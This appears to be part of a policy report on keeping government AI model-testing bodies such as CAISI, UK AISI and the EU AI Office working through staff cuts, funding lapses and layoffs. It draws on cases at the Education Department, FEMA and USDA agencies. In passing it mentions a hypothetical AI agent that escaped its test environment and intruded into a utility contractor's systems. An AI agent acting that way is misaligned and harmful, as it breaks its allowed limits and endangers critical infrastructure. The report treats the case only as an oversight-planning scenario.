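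ERS and NIFA took longer to replace the lost experience than the people. By September 2021, two-thirds of ERS's employees and almost four-fifths of NIFA's had worked there for two years or less. The share of Black employees at NIFA had also fallen, from 47% to 19%. In March 2025, GAO still listed as open its recommendations that both agencies write workforce and succession plans.

An AI institute might do better or worse than these agencies. It needs to replace far fewer people, so a handful of good hires could restore it quickly. But ERS could recruit from a large supply of economists and was free to hire, advantages an institute might lack. Both agencies also made some posts remote, giving up part of the plan to move the jobs to Kansas City. In June 2022 NIFA officials said this seemed to have widened the pool of candidates. Remote work is less useful for filling posts that require classified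 material or isolated computers.

### Rehiring after a deeper cut

The Institute of Education Sciences, the research arm of the US Education Department, is a more recent example of which staff an agency tries to replace first. It went from 192 employees in January 2025 to 22 a year later. Higher Ed Dive's *Shrinking of Education Department research arm puts mission at risk, GAO says* reports that the institute hired at least nine statisticians and research analysts between September 2025 and May 2026. Seven of them supported the national programme that tests what pupils know. The institute advertised 12 more posts that summer.

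The institute published a legally required annual report on education 11 months late, partly because the department had cancelled a contract that supported it. The next edition came out on time. The institute's two research centres recovered more slowly and opened no new grant competitions for 17 months. The department saved about $33 million in salaries and benefits and spent $19 million on the departures. In *Trump Decimated Federal Education Research Without a Strategy, New Report Shows* (Lieberman, 2026), a department spokesperson said that hiring specialists was a sign of "disciplined, agile management" and did not mean that the restructuring had failed. But the rehiring suggests that the original cut removed skills the institute still needed.

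### Pay and hiring routes

Governments usually cannot match what AI companies pay. The standard US federal pay scale stops just below $200,000 a year, and leading developers offer many researchers more than that, plus shares. UK AISI has offered technical staff an allowance on top of civil service pay, which narrows the gap but does not close it. *A Self-Imposed AI Brain Drain* (Frazier, 2025) recounts a complaint by Lynne Parker, who worked on AI policy in Trump's first term, that much higher wages lured many experts to private labs. Some people accept less money for the mission or for early access to many companies' models, but a sudden cut makes the jobs less attractive. Frazier expected the planned NIST dismissals to make candidates hesitate because the jobs no longer looked secure.

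The government can still hire AI specialists when it tries. By October 2024 a campaign under President Biden had brought in 250 "AI practitioners", and its organisers planned to hire more than 500 between September 2024 and September 2025. "AI practitioner" is a broad category, and most of those hired were probably not qualified to test advanced models.

Direct-hire authority can speed up hiring by letting an agency skip some of the usual competition for a post. The Department of Agriculture used it to rebuild ERS and NIFA, according to Federal News Network's *USDA has recovered from attrition, but new research staff is less diverse*. Other laws let certain agencies pay more than the standard scale.

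These powers only help if managers use them. In July 2024 Congress allowed the NRC to use direct hire, flexible pay, and bonuses for hiring and performance. Two years later the NRC had paid $335,000 in performance bonuses to 18 people and had not used the other two powers, GAO found. Officials blamed a reorganisation and the need to work out which skills the agency lacked, and the planning tool for that was late. Agencies also need to check whether such payments work. The NNSA offered payments to recruit and keep staff but had not regularly measured the results, according to GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2024).

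A US federal agency can also borrow people from universities, state and local governments and some nonprofits under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act. An assignment can last up to two years, with a possible extension of two more. The home institution can keep paying the person's salary, which helps when federal pay is too low. Companies cannot lend staff under this law. Outside experts can also serve as special government employees, normally for no more than 130 days a year. Under either arrangement, experts still need a security clearance for classified work, and borrowed experts take their know-how with them when they leave.

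### When testers come from the companies they test

Many of the people best able to test an advanced model learned how at a company that builds them. They know where safeguards tend to fail and which results a developer might leave out. But they may own shares in their old company, have friends there or hope to return. Those with shares could also gain from a harsh report on a rival, and those who left on bad terms may be too hard on their former employer.

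A US criminal statute bars federal employees from taking part in official matters that affect their finances. A tester with shares in a developer therefore generally has to sell them, get a waiver or stay away from that developer's models. Selling can be difficult if the company is not publicly traded. Ethics rules also normally keep new employees away from matters involving a former employer for a year, unless an official authorises them to take part.

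Conflict-of-interest rules restrict a small team more than a large one. Suppose an institute has two biology testers. One left company A six months ago, and the other owns shares in it. Neither can test company A's next model without special permission, but both count as available staff, so the institute appears to have a backup for the skill. The calculation of how likely a body is to lose a skill would understate the risk here, because it assumes that either person can do the job.

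Hiring only people who have never worked for a developer would avoid some of these conflicts, but it would exclude much of the best talent. Paul Christiano, who became the US institute's head of AI safety in 2024, had worked at OpenAI. A company background is also a political risk, as the removal of Collin Burns suggests. It seems better to hire people from developers, publish their financial interests and have a colleague with different ties repeat the most important tests. Repeating tests takes at least two people with each skill, which a body that has just lost staff may not have.

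## Does the law keep a body working when its staff are cut?

In the best-documented recent US cases, the law kept an office in existence or its staff on the payroll, but much of the work stopped. Congress requires the Institute of Education Sciences to publish national statistics, yet the institute lost about 84% of its staff in ten weeks. At the Education Department's civil rights office, court orders delayed layoffs for months while the department paid employees it had barred from working. CAISI has less protection than either office because no law establishes it.

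### Who created the AI bodies, and who could close them?

| | CAISSI | UK AISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who created it | The Commerce Department | Ministers | The European Commission, by a decision of January 2024 |
| Duties in law | None of its own | None of its own | The AI Act makes the Commission supervise general-purpose models and give that work to the Office |
| Money | Up to $10 million of NIST's funding for fiscal 2026 | A share of its department's budget | A share of the Commission's budget |
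| If no budget passes in time | Most work stops | Work continues on money that Parliament votes in advance | The EU can spend roughly a twelfth of the previous year's budget each month |
| Who could close it | The Commerce Secretary | Ministers | The Commission could reorganise it, but only EU lawmakers could remove the duties |

A 2020 law requires NIST to support research and voluntary standards for AI. If a Commerce Secretary closed CAISSI, that duty would remain, but NIST could meet it without testing any unreleased models. Administrations have already remade the centre without a vote in Congress. NIST (2025) described the change from AISI to CAISI as Lutnick's decision under Trump's direction. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced an executive order of 29 September 2026 that replaced the term "artificial intelligence", and the current name, CAISSI, probably follows from that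 order.

The British institute is in a similar position. In late 2024 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said he wanted to put it at arm's length from ministers, but it is still part of his old department. Its larger budget reflects stronger political support, which a new government could withdraw.

The EU AI Office has the firmest legal basis of the three. If the Commission stopped supervising the makers of general-purpose models, the European Parliament or a member state could take it to court for failing to act. But the AI Act lets the Commission organise its own departments and sets no staffing level for the Office. The Office has also recruited technical specialists on fixed-term contracts, so it could lose them if the Commission let those contracts expire.

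### Bills to put the US centre into law

In February 2026 four senators from both parties introduced the Future of AI Innovation Act, which would write the centre into law and make it easier for the government to hire technical AI experts, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center*. An earlier version passed a Senate committee in 2024 but never became law.

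In the House, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, has led two attempts. One is a draft of nearly 270 pages, written with the Democrat Lori Trahan, that would authorise $100 million a year for three years, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. The other is a shorter bill, which the House Science Committee approved unanimously in June. It would authorise $20 million a year until fiscal 2032, an amount Obernolte called "insufficient", Roll Call reported. He proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million but withdrew it because the committee had postponed the question of funding.

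As it stood in June, the shorter bill would have protected the centre's existence but capped the number of "critical technical experts" it could hire, who are the hardest staff to replace. Obernolte proposed removing the cap but withdrew that amendment too.

A committee has approved the bill, but the full House, the Senate and the president must also agree. The bill would name the body the Center for AI Security and Innovation. In November NIST was still using the name CAISSI and the tasks the Commerce Secretary had set, which suggests the bill had not become law.

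Supporters also disagree about what to protect. Obernolte said it was unhealthy for each administration to "spin up a brand-new agency", and he called the centre's model evaluations essential for other regulators. Kratsios, the White House science adviser, backed a statute at the same hearing but wanted the centre to focus on standards, according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*. A law that required only standards work would do little to protect the staff who test models.

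The longer draft would stop states from regulating how companies develop the most advanced models. It would also require large developers to report critical safety incidents to the federal government. Depending on the final wording, the draft could override California's reporting law and the duty that law places on Cal OES.

### What each kind of rule protects

A statutory duty stops officials from openly abandoning a task. This protection mattered in February 2025, when the White House budget office and the government's personnel office told agencies to seek the "maximum elimination of functions that are not statutorily mandated" (quoted in U.S. Department of Education Office of Inspector General, *Review of U.S. Department of Education Changes in Staffing and Operations*, 2026). Such a rule would allow almost all of CAISSI's work to be cut. But statutes seldom specify how many people must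 perform a duty, and a duty has little force if nobody can sue to enforce it.

An earmarked appropriation reserves money for a purpose, while the sums in the House bills are authorisations, which only permit Congress to provide the money later. CAISI's earmark for 2026 is weak because "up to" $10 million sets a maximum but no minimum. A 1974 law generally stops a president from withholding appropriated money for policy reasons, but enforcing it can take a long time. Education Week's *Ed. Dept. Meets Research Spending Deadline* (2026) reports that the budget office held back much of the Institute of Education Sciences' fiscal 2025 money until the middle of 2026. Campaigners sued, and in September a judge told the institute to spend the money before it expired at the end of the month. The institute committed all but about $3.5 million of the $768 million.

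That lawsuit saved the funding but not the staff's jobs. Lieberman reported that in late November the budget office had still not released more than $450 million of the institute's 2026 appropriation. An AI institute that received a year's funding in the last three months of the year could buy computing power, but it would struggle to recruit testers in time.

Layoff rules and civil-service status protect individual employees. Layoff rules mainly determine who is laid off first and how much notice they get, and an agency that follows them can still abolish a whole team. Permanent civil servants can appeal to an independent board against a dismissal they think is unjustified, though in January 2025 Trump ordered weaker protection for many jobs that influence policy. Neither protection prevents managers from giving a tester other work.

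Court orders can stop a layoff while judges consider whether it is legal, but higher courts often lift them. In July 2025 the Supreme Court let the administration go ahead with its plans for layoffs at most large agencies, without deciding whether any particular plan was lawful. Six days later it also let the Education Department's layoffs go ahead. Even an order that stays in force may preserve the jobs without keeping the work going, as at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau.

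Congress can act more decisively than a court when its members agree. GAO noted that the law ending the autumn 2025 funding lapse cancelled the layoffs agencies had made between 1 October and 12 November. The law did not undo the much larger cuts from earlier that year.

### What can continue in a funding lapse?

When appropriations run out, the Antideficiency Act bars US agencies from spending money they don't have and from accepting unpaid work. The main exception is for "emergencies involving the safety of human life or the protection of property". In 1990 Congress narrowed this exception by excluding "ongoing, regular functions" unless stopping them would imminently threaten life or property. Agencies may also do work that the Constitution or another law requires them to continue, and they can spend unexpired money left over from earlier years.

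Most model testing would probably not qualify under the emergency exception. A scheduled test of an unreleased model is a regular function, and before the test nobody knows whether the model poses a threat. The case for continuing to test would be stronger if officials already had evidence that a model about to be released could, for example, break into power plant control systems. Testing that directly supported a military operation might also continue.

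The funding lapse of autumn 2025 went on for 43 days, while testers may have at most 30 days with a model before its release. A lapse that long could therefore cover the whole testing period, and the developer would not have to wait for it to end, because the testing arrangement is voluntary.

Incident response has a better claim to continue, at least while the incident lasts. In the hypothetical break-in at the water utilities' maintenance company, CISA could keep people at work to contain the attack and warn other utilities. It could probably justify calling in a CAISSI specialist to read the agent's records if the specialist's help was needed to stop the intrusion. Once the danger had passed, finding out why the agent escaped and revising the guidance would usually have to wait.

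The other way to keep working is to spend leftover money. Congress has usually let NIST carry unspent research money into later years, so CAISI could in principle continue some testing until that ran out. With a budget of about $10 million a year, it is unlikely to have much in reserve. The ban on unpaid work generally stops an agency from letting furloughed testers volunteer.

### The Institute of Education Sciences

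The education research institute had the legal protection that CAISI's supporters want. Congress created it by statute, gave it a budget of nearly $800 million a year and required it to publish statistics on American schools. On 20 January 2025 it had 191 employees. The U.S. Department of Education Office of Inspector General estimated that by 31 March the department had given layoff notices to 131 of them and another 30 had left or agreed to leave, so about 30 remained.

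The inspector general found that the teams responsible for collecting and reporting those statistics had nobody left. Teams elsewhere in the department were also empty. According to FedScoop's *Education CIO office lost more than half of its employees*, they included the teams that carried out cybersecurity reviews, even though federal law requires the reviews.

The inspector general's review covers only the first ten weeks, and the department limited what the auditors could see. It cancelled interviews with staff and insisted that its lawyers attend any new ones. The auditors had to use Microsoft Office and Teams to work out who had gone. The department objected that readers might think it had stopped meeting its obligations, and said it had kept meeting them for more than a year. The inspector general replied that the department had provided no evidence of this, K-12 Dive reported.

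The institute's later record partly supports both sides. The 2025 edition of its legally required report on education did not appear until May 2026, but the 2026 edition was on time. In a statement quoted in FedScoop's *Trump’s push for more admissions data collides with a hollowed-out Education Department*, Peggy Carr, who ran the institute's statistics centre until February 2025, wrote that even a dozen people could not fulfil the centre's legal duties. The centre had 12 employees in January 2026. Since then it has gained some staff and published its main annual report, though Lieberman described the 2025 edition as thinner than usual.

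The department had some idea of the legal risk before it cut staff. In February 2025 officials listed 166 people at the institute whose work included legally required tasks. IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Cuts Nearly 90% of Federal Education Research Staff* described this as an estimate of how many were needed, though fewer might have been enough, since some of the 166 may have spent only part of the week on required tasks. Even so, a staff of 22 a year later was far too small to keep all of that work going as before.

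A lawsuit over the cuts failed. On 18 November 2026 Judge Stephanie Gallagher wrote that the only document from the time of the decision that the government had produced was a one-page staff chart with the laid-off staff marked in red. She called the record "quite literally a paper-thin one". But she ruled that the plaintiffs had no standing to sue, because they had not shown that the remedy they asked for would repair the harm to them. So a statute can impose a duty that an agency seems to neglect, and still leave nobody able to enforce it.

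The department has since reversed some of the cuts by choice. It rehired seven people after paying about $300,000 in severance. It had also cancelled 108 of the institute's contracts, worth about $791 million in total, and taken back $136 million of the money committed to them. It later put more than $83 million into 32 of these contracts. Lieberman counted these as reinstated, but Higher Ed Dive noted GAO's warning that some of the money could have gone to settlements with the contractors.

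One cancelled contract had supplied the outside experts who judge research proposals. In late September 2026 the department still had not replaced it, although applications for five sets of grants were due on 1 October. The law required careful review of the proposals and Congress had funded the grants, but neither guaranteed that there would be reviewers.

### Paid not to work at the civil rights office

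The Education Department's Office for Civil Rights investigates complaints of discrimination in schools and universities. In March 2025, 299 of its roughly 575 employees received layoff notices. The department put them on paid leave from 21 March, barred them from working and closed seven of the office's 12 regional branches.

Two court orders then stopped the department from dismissing them. The Supreme Court suspended the first on 14 July, so the department could dismiss the research institute's staff on 1 August. The second order, issued on 18 June, applied only to the civil rights office and stayed in force until an appeals court suspended it on 29 September. By then the department had brought back 85 people. In October, during the funding lapse, it sent layoff notices to another 137. If all the layoffs had gone ahead, the office would have had about 60 employees.

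GAO estimated the cost of the paid leave from the department's statement that it was spending "nearly $1 million per week" on salaries and benefits:

38 weeks × $750,000 to $1 million = $28.5 million to $38 million

The range is rough because the department gave no exact weekly figure, and the range excludes severance and legal costs. The department told GAO that it had analysed the costs and savings of the layoffs, but it had not written the analysis down.

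Department officials also said the office had kept up with its work without the missing staff. From 11 March to 23 September 2025, the office received 9,269 complaints and resolved 7,072, dismissing 90% of those it resolved. Its backlog grew by about 98 cases a week in the last three months of that period. Dismissals are often proper, and they made up 81% of resolved complaints in 2019–20, so the high rate doesn't prove the office did bad work. Cases that ended with a school agreeing to change something fell from 518 in 2024 to 177 in 2025, according to Higher Ed Dive's *Education Department paid laid-off OCR staff $38M while dismissing most complaints*. That drop is a better sign of trouble than the dismissal rate. Such agreements often become rarer when a new president takes over, but there were still 265 in 2021, President Biden's first year.

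In December 2025 the department recalled the 247 people who were still on leave, and in early January 2026 it cancelled the layoffs. A department spokeswoman later told K-12 Dive that a court had ordered them back to work. According to GAO, the department chose to recall them to help with existing complaints while still intending to dismiss them. Either way, the June injunction had helped keep most of them employed long enough to come back, whereas nearly all of the research institute's staff had gone.

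An order like this would help an AI institute less. A civil rights investigator can reopen a file after nine months, but a model tester locked out for that long would return to new models and tests, and the models the team had meant to check would already be in use. To keep an institute working, a judge would have to restore the testers' access to computers and models as well as their salaries.

### The clause that protects FEMA

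After Hurricane Katrina, Congress protected FEMA more directly. Under the Post-Katrina Act of 2006, the Homeland Security Secretary may not "substantially or significantly reduce" FEMA's responsibilities or its capability to carry them out, unless a later law allows it. The Secretary also may not divert FEMA's assets to other parts of the department for continuing use. Because the law protects FEMA's capability as well as its responsibilities, it should in theory prevent an administration from keeping the agency's name and tasks while removing the people who do the work.

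The clause did not stop FEMA from losing nearly a fifth of its staff. A coalition relied on it to sue over the expired terms of temporary disaster workers, but the government later offered new terms, which may leave a court with less to remedy. Courts have not settled how large a loss counts as "substantial", or who can sue over one.

Capability is also hard to prove, especially now that FEMA has suspended its staffing targets. GAO wants Congress to consider requiring FEMA to analyze its workforce and report the results before each hurricane season. That requirement would be simpler to enforce, because a court or committee can check whether an analysis exists much more easily than it can judge whether an agency is too weak.

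FEMA's clause would suit CAISI only with changes. It would need a measure of capability, such as the ability to complete cyber and biological tests of a new model within 30 days. It would have to cover transfers to the White House, since a ban on moving people within the Commerce Department would not have applied to the plan to move the centre's three senior officials there. Someone would also need the power to enforce it. Congress has already given the head of GAO the power to sue over illegally withheld money, but GAO has hardly ever used it.

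### The case for letting governments reshape agencies

Elected governments need to be able to change what agencies do, because otherwise voters could replace their leaders without changing policy. Agencies can also stop serving their purpose well. An internal report by Amber Northern, an adviser at the Education Department, found the department's research institute slow and out of touch with classrooms, according to The EDU Ledger's *Institute of Education Sciences Has Lost Touch With Classrooms, Internal Report Finds*. Northern works for the administration that made the cuts, but it would be fair under any president to complain that a study takes years to reach teachers.

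The argument is especially strong for AI. A statute from November 2023 might have required tests designed for chatbots and left the institute short of people who could test agents. Guaranteeing a number of staff could also protect people whose skills were out of date, and would stop ministers, who answer to voters, from moving the money to something more urgent.

But that argument is about who should choose an agency's work, and in the United States that choice belongs partly to Congress, which is also elected. An administration that no longer wants a task Congress has required can ask Congress to change the law. The Education Department instead left its statutory duties in place, removed most of the people who performed them, and explained the decision in one page.

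CAISI is a harder case because Congress has given it no duties. A short statute could require the government to test the most advanced models for serious dangers, let the centre choose the methods, and make the Commerce Secretary report to Congress before cutting or moving the testers. A new administration could still change priorities, replace the director and shrink the team, but it would have to explain to Congress beforehand who would do the testing.

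## What can a body do before a cut and in the first weeks after it?

Before a cut, a body can decide which work it would stop, train a second person for the work it would keep, and put its records and contracts in order. Afterwards, it has to secure its accounts, settle who can make decisions, and tell people what it no longer does. US agencies follow detailed rules for keeping their most important work going through a disaster, and much of the method also applies to staff cuts. But the rules mainly plan for about a month of disruption, after which people return to their usual jobs. A body that has permanently lost its testers also needs a plan for the months after that.

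### What the US continuity rules require

FEMA writes the continuity rules for the federal executive branch and last revised them in August 2024. Its *Federal Continuity Directive* (2024) on programme management covers leadership, records and exercises, and its *Federal Continuity Directive* (2024) on essential functions explains how to choose the work that must continue. The details may change because Trump ordered a review of all national continuity policies, due by 15 September 2025, according to Wiley Connect's *Trump EO on Preparedness and Resilience Could Signal Major Shifts*. State bodies such as Cal OES can use a parallel guide, which FEMA (2024) describes as a resource for state and local governments, companies and others.

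An agency starts planning by listing its main tasks and the legal authority for each. From these it picks out its essential functions, the tasks it cannot put off even in an emergency. For each essential function, it sets a "maximum tolerable downtime", the longest interruption it can accept before the mission suffers serious harm. It then records what the function needs, including staff, computers, records, outside partners and money for 30 days.

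The staffing entry has to be specific. FEMA's example is four licensed civil engineers with secret clearance and experience inspecting roads and bridges, at a backup site within eight hours. An AI institute might write "two biologists with secret clearance who have already run our tests on an earlier model, within three days".

Planners then score each threat. FEMA's simplified formula, written out in full, is

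risk = likelihood × vulnerability × impact

with each factor on a scale from 1 to 5. Suppose an institute's only biology testers are recent hires. It might rate a mass dismissal of probationary staff at 3 for likelihood and 5 for the other two factors, which gives 75. A flood in its offices might score 1 × 2 × 3, or 6, because the staff could work elsewhere. These scores are guesses, and multiplying them does not make them precise. But a manager who fills in the form for a staff cut as well as a flood will probably spend the preparation money differently.

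The rest of the method sets out who takes over, with what powers and records, and how the agency gets back to normal.

| Element | What FEMA requires | What changes if staff will not return |
|---|---|---|
| Essential functions | Resume within 12 hours of activating the plan and continue for at least 30 days | Other work also needs a time limit, in months |
| Order of succession | At least three positions that can take over each leading post, listed by title | Someone must check that capable people still hold those positions |
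| Delegated authority | Written powers to decide, sign and spend, some of them tied to trained individuals | New people need the training and the powers |
| Essential records | Several copies in different places, with instructions for reaching them | Experts must also write down what they know |
| Devolution, the transfer of duties to another office | A trained group elsewhere takes over and later hands the work back | The other office needs money and posts to keep the work |
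| Return to normal | Staff resume their usual duties at the old site or a new one | Leaders must decide what a smaller body will do |

### Where the rules assume that people will come back

FEMA includes "staff unavailability" among the events that may trigger a continuity plan, and "hiring and training replacement personnel" among the recovery tasks, so the rules give some attention to permanent staff losses. But most of the other recovery tasks concern buildings, supplies and records. The planners mainly had in mind an office that people temporarily cannot reach.

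Rosters of continuity staff must include names, office numbers and government mobile numbers, but an employee usually loses both phones on the day of dismissal. In February 2025, the Energy Department struggled to reach nuclear security staff it was trying to recall, because they had lost their work email. A body should ask employees in advance for a personal number and permission to use it.

A larger problem is the label "nonessential," which FEMA applies to any function an agency can defer until after an emergency. An institute can put off new test methods for 30 days with little harm, but after two years it could be testing for outdated dangers. The label could also mislead officials looking for savings, especially after the February 2025 instruction to cut anything not required by statute.

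A small centre may not appear in its department's plan. Under the rules, a department lists the functions that serve the whole organisation's lasting mission, and its leaders decide how far to apply the method to individual components. The Commerce Department could therefore reasonably leave model testing off its list, so the US centre needs its own list even if the department's paperwork is complete.

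Orders of succession also work less well after a wave of departures, because the deputies may have gone too. FEMA had four acting heads between January 2025 and July 2026, the highest turnover in at least 15 years, according to GAO. It helps to have what FEMA calls a passive trigger, a rule that takes effect when no leader is available to give the order. For example, if nobody has confirmed who is in charge by noon, the head of testing acts as director until someone does. This covers a sudden gap, although a superior can still appoint somebody else.

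### Minimum crews in a body of 30

A minimum crew is the smallest group that can perform a function properly. Suppose an institute has 30 staff in eight teams, each at its minimum crew, and must shrink to 20.

| Team | Minimum crew | After an equal cut | After closing standards and research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty rota | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber testing | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Biology testing | 4 | 3 | 4 |
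| Secure computing | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Company agreements | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Management | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Standards | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Research | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 30 | 20 | 20 |

Cutting every team equally leaves each one with too few people to do its work, though it looks fair and spares managers an argument. Secure computing would depend on one person, whose illness could stop all the testing. If the institute closes standards and research instead, the other six teams stay fully staffed and can still do their work properly.

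The closures would leave companies without new guidance and cause the remaining testers to fall gradually behind the models. The real US centre would also face a legal complication, because NIST's legal duty covers AI standards, not model tests. If the centre closed its standards work, NIST's already depleted Information Technology Laboratory would have to take on more.

Leaders should also decide in advance what to cut next. With 16 people, this institute could keep five teams at full size by closing biology testing. But biology testers are probably the hardest to replace, so it might prefer to run a smaller duty rota and look for other savings. The testers should take part in that discussion, and few will have time for it during a two-week resignation offer.

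Team leaders have an interest in saying they need large crews. A body can check this by running a function for a week with only the named crew and recording what goes wrong. FEMA already requires something similar of federal agencies, which must hold an exercise for each mission-essential function at least every two years. An AI body should do it more often, since the models and tests change within months.

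### How many people does one desk need?

A duty desk that is open day and night shows why some crews cannot shrink much. A week has 168 hours, and one person works about 40 of them:

168 ÷ 40 = 4.2 people

Keeping one seat on the desk filled around the clock takes 8,736 hours a year. Someone who works 40 hours a week and is away for eight weeks a year because of holidays, illness and training works 1,760 hours. Since 8,736 ÷ 1,760 is just under 5, a rota of five can fill the seat with almost no time to spare.

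If one of the five leaves, the desk is empty for about 33 hours a week unless the others work overtime. The institute could instead staff it for 12 hours a day and have someone take urgent calls at home overnight. The daytime desk would then need about 2.5 people, including cover for leave. This arrangement may be enough for a body that gets few reports, but an officer who spends half the night on an incident can't work the next morning.

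### Why departures will not follow the plan

The plan to close standards and research works only if those ten people are the ones who leave. If ten of the 30 employees left at random, the chance that it would be exactly those ten is about one in 30 million. On average, between six and seven of the ten would come from the six teams the institute wanted to protect. There would be a 29% chance that at least one of the two-person teams lost both members.

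Voluntary departures may do more harm than random losses would, because the testers probably have the best offers elsewhere. The ranking rules for a formal layoff also do not guarantee that the right people stay.

The institute would close standards and research by moving their remaining staff, six or seven people on average, to fill gaps elsewhere. A standards writer could learn to take in reports within weeks, but learning to judge a biological test would take longer. How well the plan works therefore depends on what those people learned before the cut.

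Managers can also ask their department to exempt certain jobs from a resignation offer. They will have a better chance if they send a list of names and functions on the day the offer is announced. FEMA made no such exemptions in its 2025 offers.

### Six preparations and the evidence for them

Most of the evidence for preparing comes from bodies that had not prepared. Their cases show what kind of harm can follow a cut, but not how much of it a plan would have prevented.

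The first step is to list the essential functions and crews, because the other preparations depend on that list. A body can write one without waiting for instructions. While most of FEMA waited for a presidential review council, officials in two regions told GAO they had begun some workforce planning exercises on their own. A list cannot stop an administration that is determined to cut, though. The Education Department had one for its research institute and still cut staff far below the level it called for.

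Training two people for each critical skill lowers the chance of losing that skill, as the earlier calculations showed, but only if the same event is unlikely to remove both. NIFA, the farm research funder, lost almost its whole budget team in one year. FEMA tells agencies to find "single points of failure", duplicate them and spread them out so that one event can disrupt only a small part. The guidance mainly concerns sites and equipment, but it applies just as well to types of employment. If both biology testers are on probation or work for the same contractor, one decision can remove them both. It is safer to have one long-serving employee and one on a fixed term, ideally in different teams.

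This training takes time from current work. If the nine testers in the example each spent one day in ten learning a colleague's job, the institute would lose the work of almost one full-time tester. A team already at its minimum crew will struggle to spare the time, so it is best to start while the team still has staff to spare.

Written test procedures let a second person do the work without the first. They should record the model version, its settings, the tools it could use, the number of attempts, the scoring rule and the mistakes that previous testers made. CISA's catalogue of software flaws, which follows a clear procedure, has grown steadily. This is encouraging but indirect evidence that such procedures help, since cataloguing flaws is also simpler than testing a model.

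A procedure also needs a rehearsal, in which the second person runs the test from the document while its author stays silent. Agencies tend to postpone this kind of work when staff or money run short. El Nuevo Día's *“Significativamente limitada” la capacidad de FEMA de responder a una emergencia nacional* (2026), citing The Washington Post, reported that the FEMA office that writes the continuity rules had some employees on furlough and postponed exercises and training during the February 2026 funding lapse. An internal email warned that the country's ability to keep its government running in an emergency was at greater risk. A DHS spokeswoman replied that trips essential to national security could still go ahead.

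Documents can also go out of date just when people need them. FEMA's guides to deploying its own staff and borrowing others were under revision in September 2025 and still unfinished in April 2026, and officials could not give GAO a completion date. A body that is rewriting a procedure should keep the old version in force until the new one is ready.

Shared evaluation software should make it easier for a new colleague or another institute to take over a test, though this benefit has not been measured. UK AISI has offered its own framework, Inspect, as free software since 2024. If an institute writes its tests in a widely used framework, a recruit may already know how to run them. Whoever takes over a test still needs the judgement to interpret an unusual result, and an institute cannot publish its most sensitive biological tests.

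Staggered contract renewals reduce the damage from one missed deadline or one budget lapse. If the contracts for computing power, secure hosting and outside reviewers all end on 30 September, the last day of the US fiscal year, a budget lapse the next day could stop all three. With different end dates, most would continue. US law generally allows a one-year service contract to start in one fiscal year and end in the next, so a manager can usually stagger the dates.

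Funding for FEMA's helpline lapsed and CISA nearly lost its contract for the CVE catalogue, which shows how much can depend on a single renewal. Very short contracts are also risky, because somebody has to keep renewing them. FEMA requires agencies to plan for contracts to support essential functions through at least 30 days of disruption, but an institute with few purchasing staff should aim for much longer. Staggering renewal dates gives no protection if an official cancels contracts all at once, as the Education Department did with many of its research contracts.

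Agreements with developers should name positions, not people. Otherwise a departure can leave companies unsure whom to call, as the cuts at CISA did. An agreement can give two positions the power to accept a model for testing, provide a mailbox that several people read, and specify what happens if the institute cannot finish a test. It should also specify who holds the passwords or keys to the model.

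A well-written agreement can still fail if nobody checks the contact details. FEMA requires agencies to test their contact lists for important partners every month. Doing the same for a handful of developers would take the institute about an hour. The institute should also ask each developer to name who would answer if its safety team shrank or its main contact left.

### The first day

The most urgent job after a cut is to secure accounts and data. If a technician starts by disabling the only administrator's account, the institute may lock itself out of its own test computers, so a second administrator should first confirm that they can log in. The technician can then change shared passwords, revoke former staff's access and preserve their files and mail. Developers also need to cancel any model access they gave to named people who have left.

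Someone also needs to check for tests that are still running. An AI agent in a test environment needs a person to watch it, and the person who started it may have just lost access to the building. Stopping the run and saving its records is safer unless another tester can take over immediately.

Next, the senior remaining official names acting decision-makers in writing. At a minimum, staff need to know who can issue an urgent warning, commit money, accept a model from a developer and decide whether a finding is classified. FEMA notes that some of these powers depend on a person's training and certification. An acting director may therefore be unable to sign a contract, in which case the institute would have to borrow a contracting officer from its parent agency.

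By the evening, the director should know who can still work. The payroll is not a reliable list, because it includes people on paid leave. FEMA's target is to account for continuity staff within 12 hours of activating a plan and for every employee in the affected area within five days. An institute of 20 people should be able to account for everyone on the first day and record the last working date of anyone about to leave. Those people need to begin their handovers immediately, because US agencies generally cannot accept unpaid help from them later.

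### The first week

Partners need to know what work has stopped, or they will assume that someone is still doing it. A useful notice is specific. It might read, "We have not read reports that arrived after Tuesday. For an urgent incident, call this number. We cannot accept new models for biological testing until at least March." It should also name whoever has taken over any of the work.

FEMA (2026) published a notice of this kind in April 2026, when its disaster fund fell below $3 billion during the DHS funding lapse. FEMA said it would keep paying survivors for urgent needs and funding emergency work that was still under way. It would delay reimbursement for completed work, along with most grants for long-term rebuilding and for reducing future damage. FEMA was short of money, but the same format would suit a shortage of staff. FEMA also used the notice to blame Democrats in Congress.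 A technical body should avoid partisan blame if it wants companies of all political leanings to trust it.

Being this open carries a security risk. Announcing that nobody is watching for a certain kind of attack helps attackers as well as partners, and under the continuity rules agencies are supposed to protect information about their weaknesses. The institute can give developers and other agencies the details in confidence and publish only its general situation and the emergency number.

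The same week, experienced staff should review every open case and ask whether anyone is in danger now, when the result will stop being useful, and who else could do the work. An agent that still has access to a utility's computers should be dealt with first. A test of a model due for release in ten days should come before a more interesting study with no deadline.

A cut will leave some testing unfinished. Suppose a team planned 12 tests of a model and completed seven before it lost two people. It should send the developer those seven results and list the other five as not done. If it reported only "no serious problems found", readers would think the model had passed all 12. Staff should also close or transfer some cases, with a written reason, so that they can clear the rest.

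### The first month

By the end of the month, the body should have a record of all suspended work. Each entry should give the date the work stopped, who decided to stop it, who relied on it, what a restart would need and when someone will review the decision. This takes a few minutes per task while people still remember the details. After a year, the body may find it hard even to work out which tests it used to run.

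FEMA's 30-day minimum is a good point for the first full review. Leaders should decide whether to restart, transfer or end each suspended task, since partners can't plan around an indefinite pause. They should also check how much overtime the remaining staff are working, since a duty desk that depends on four people working the hours of five is unlikely to last.

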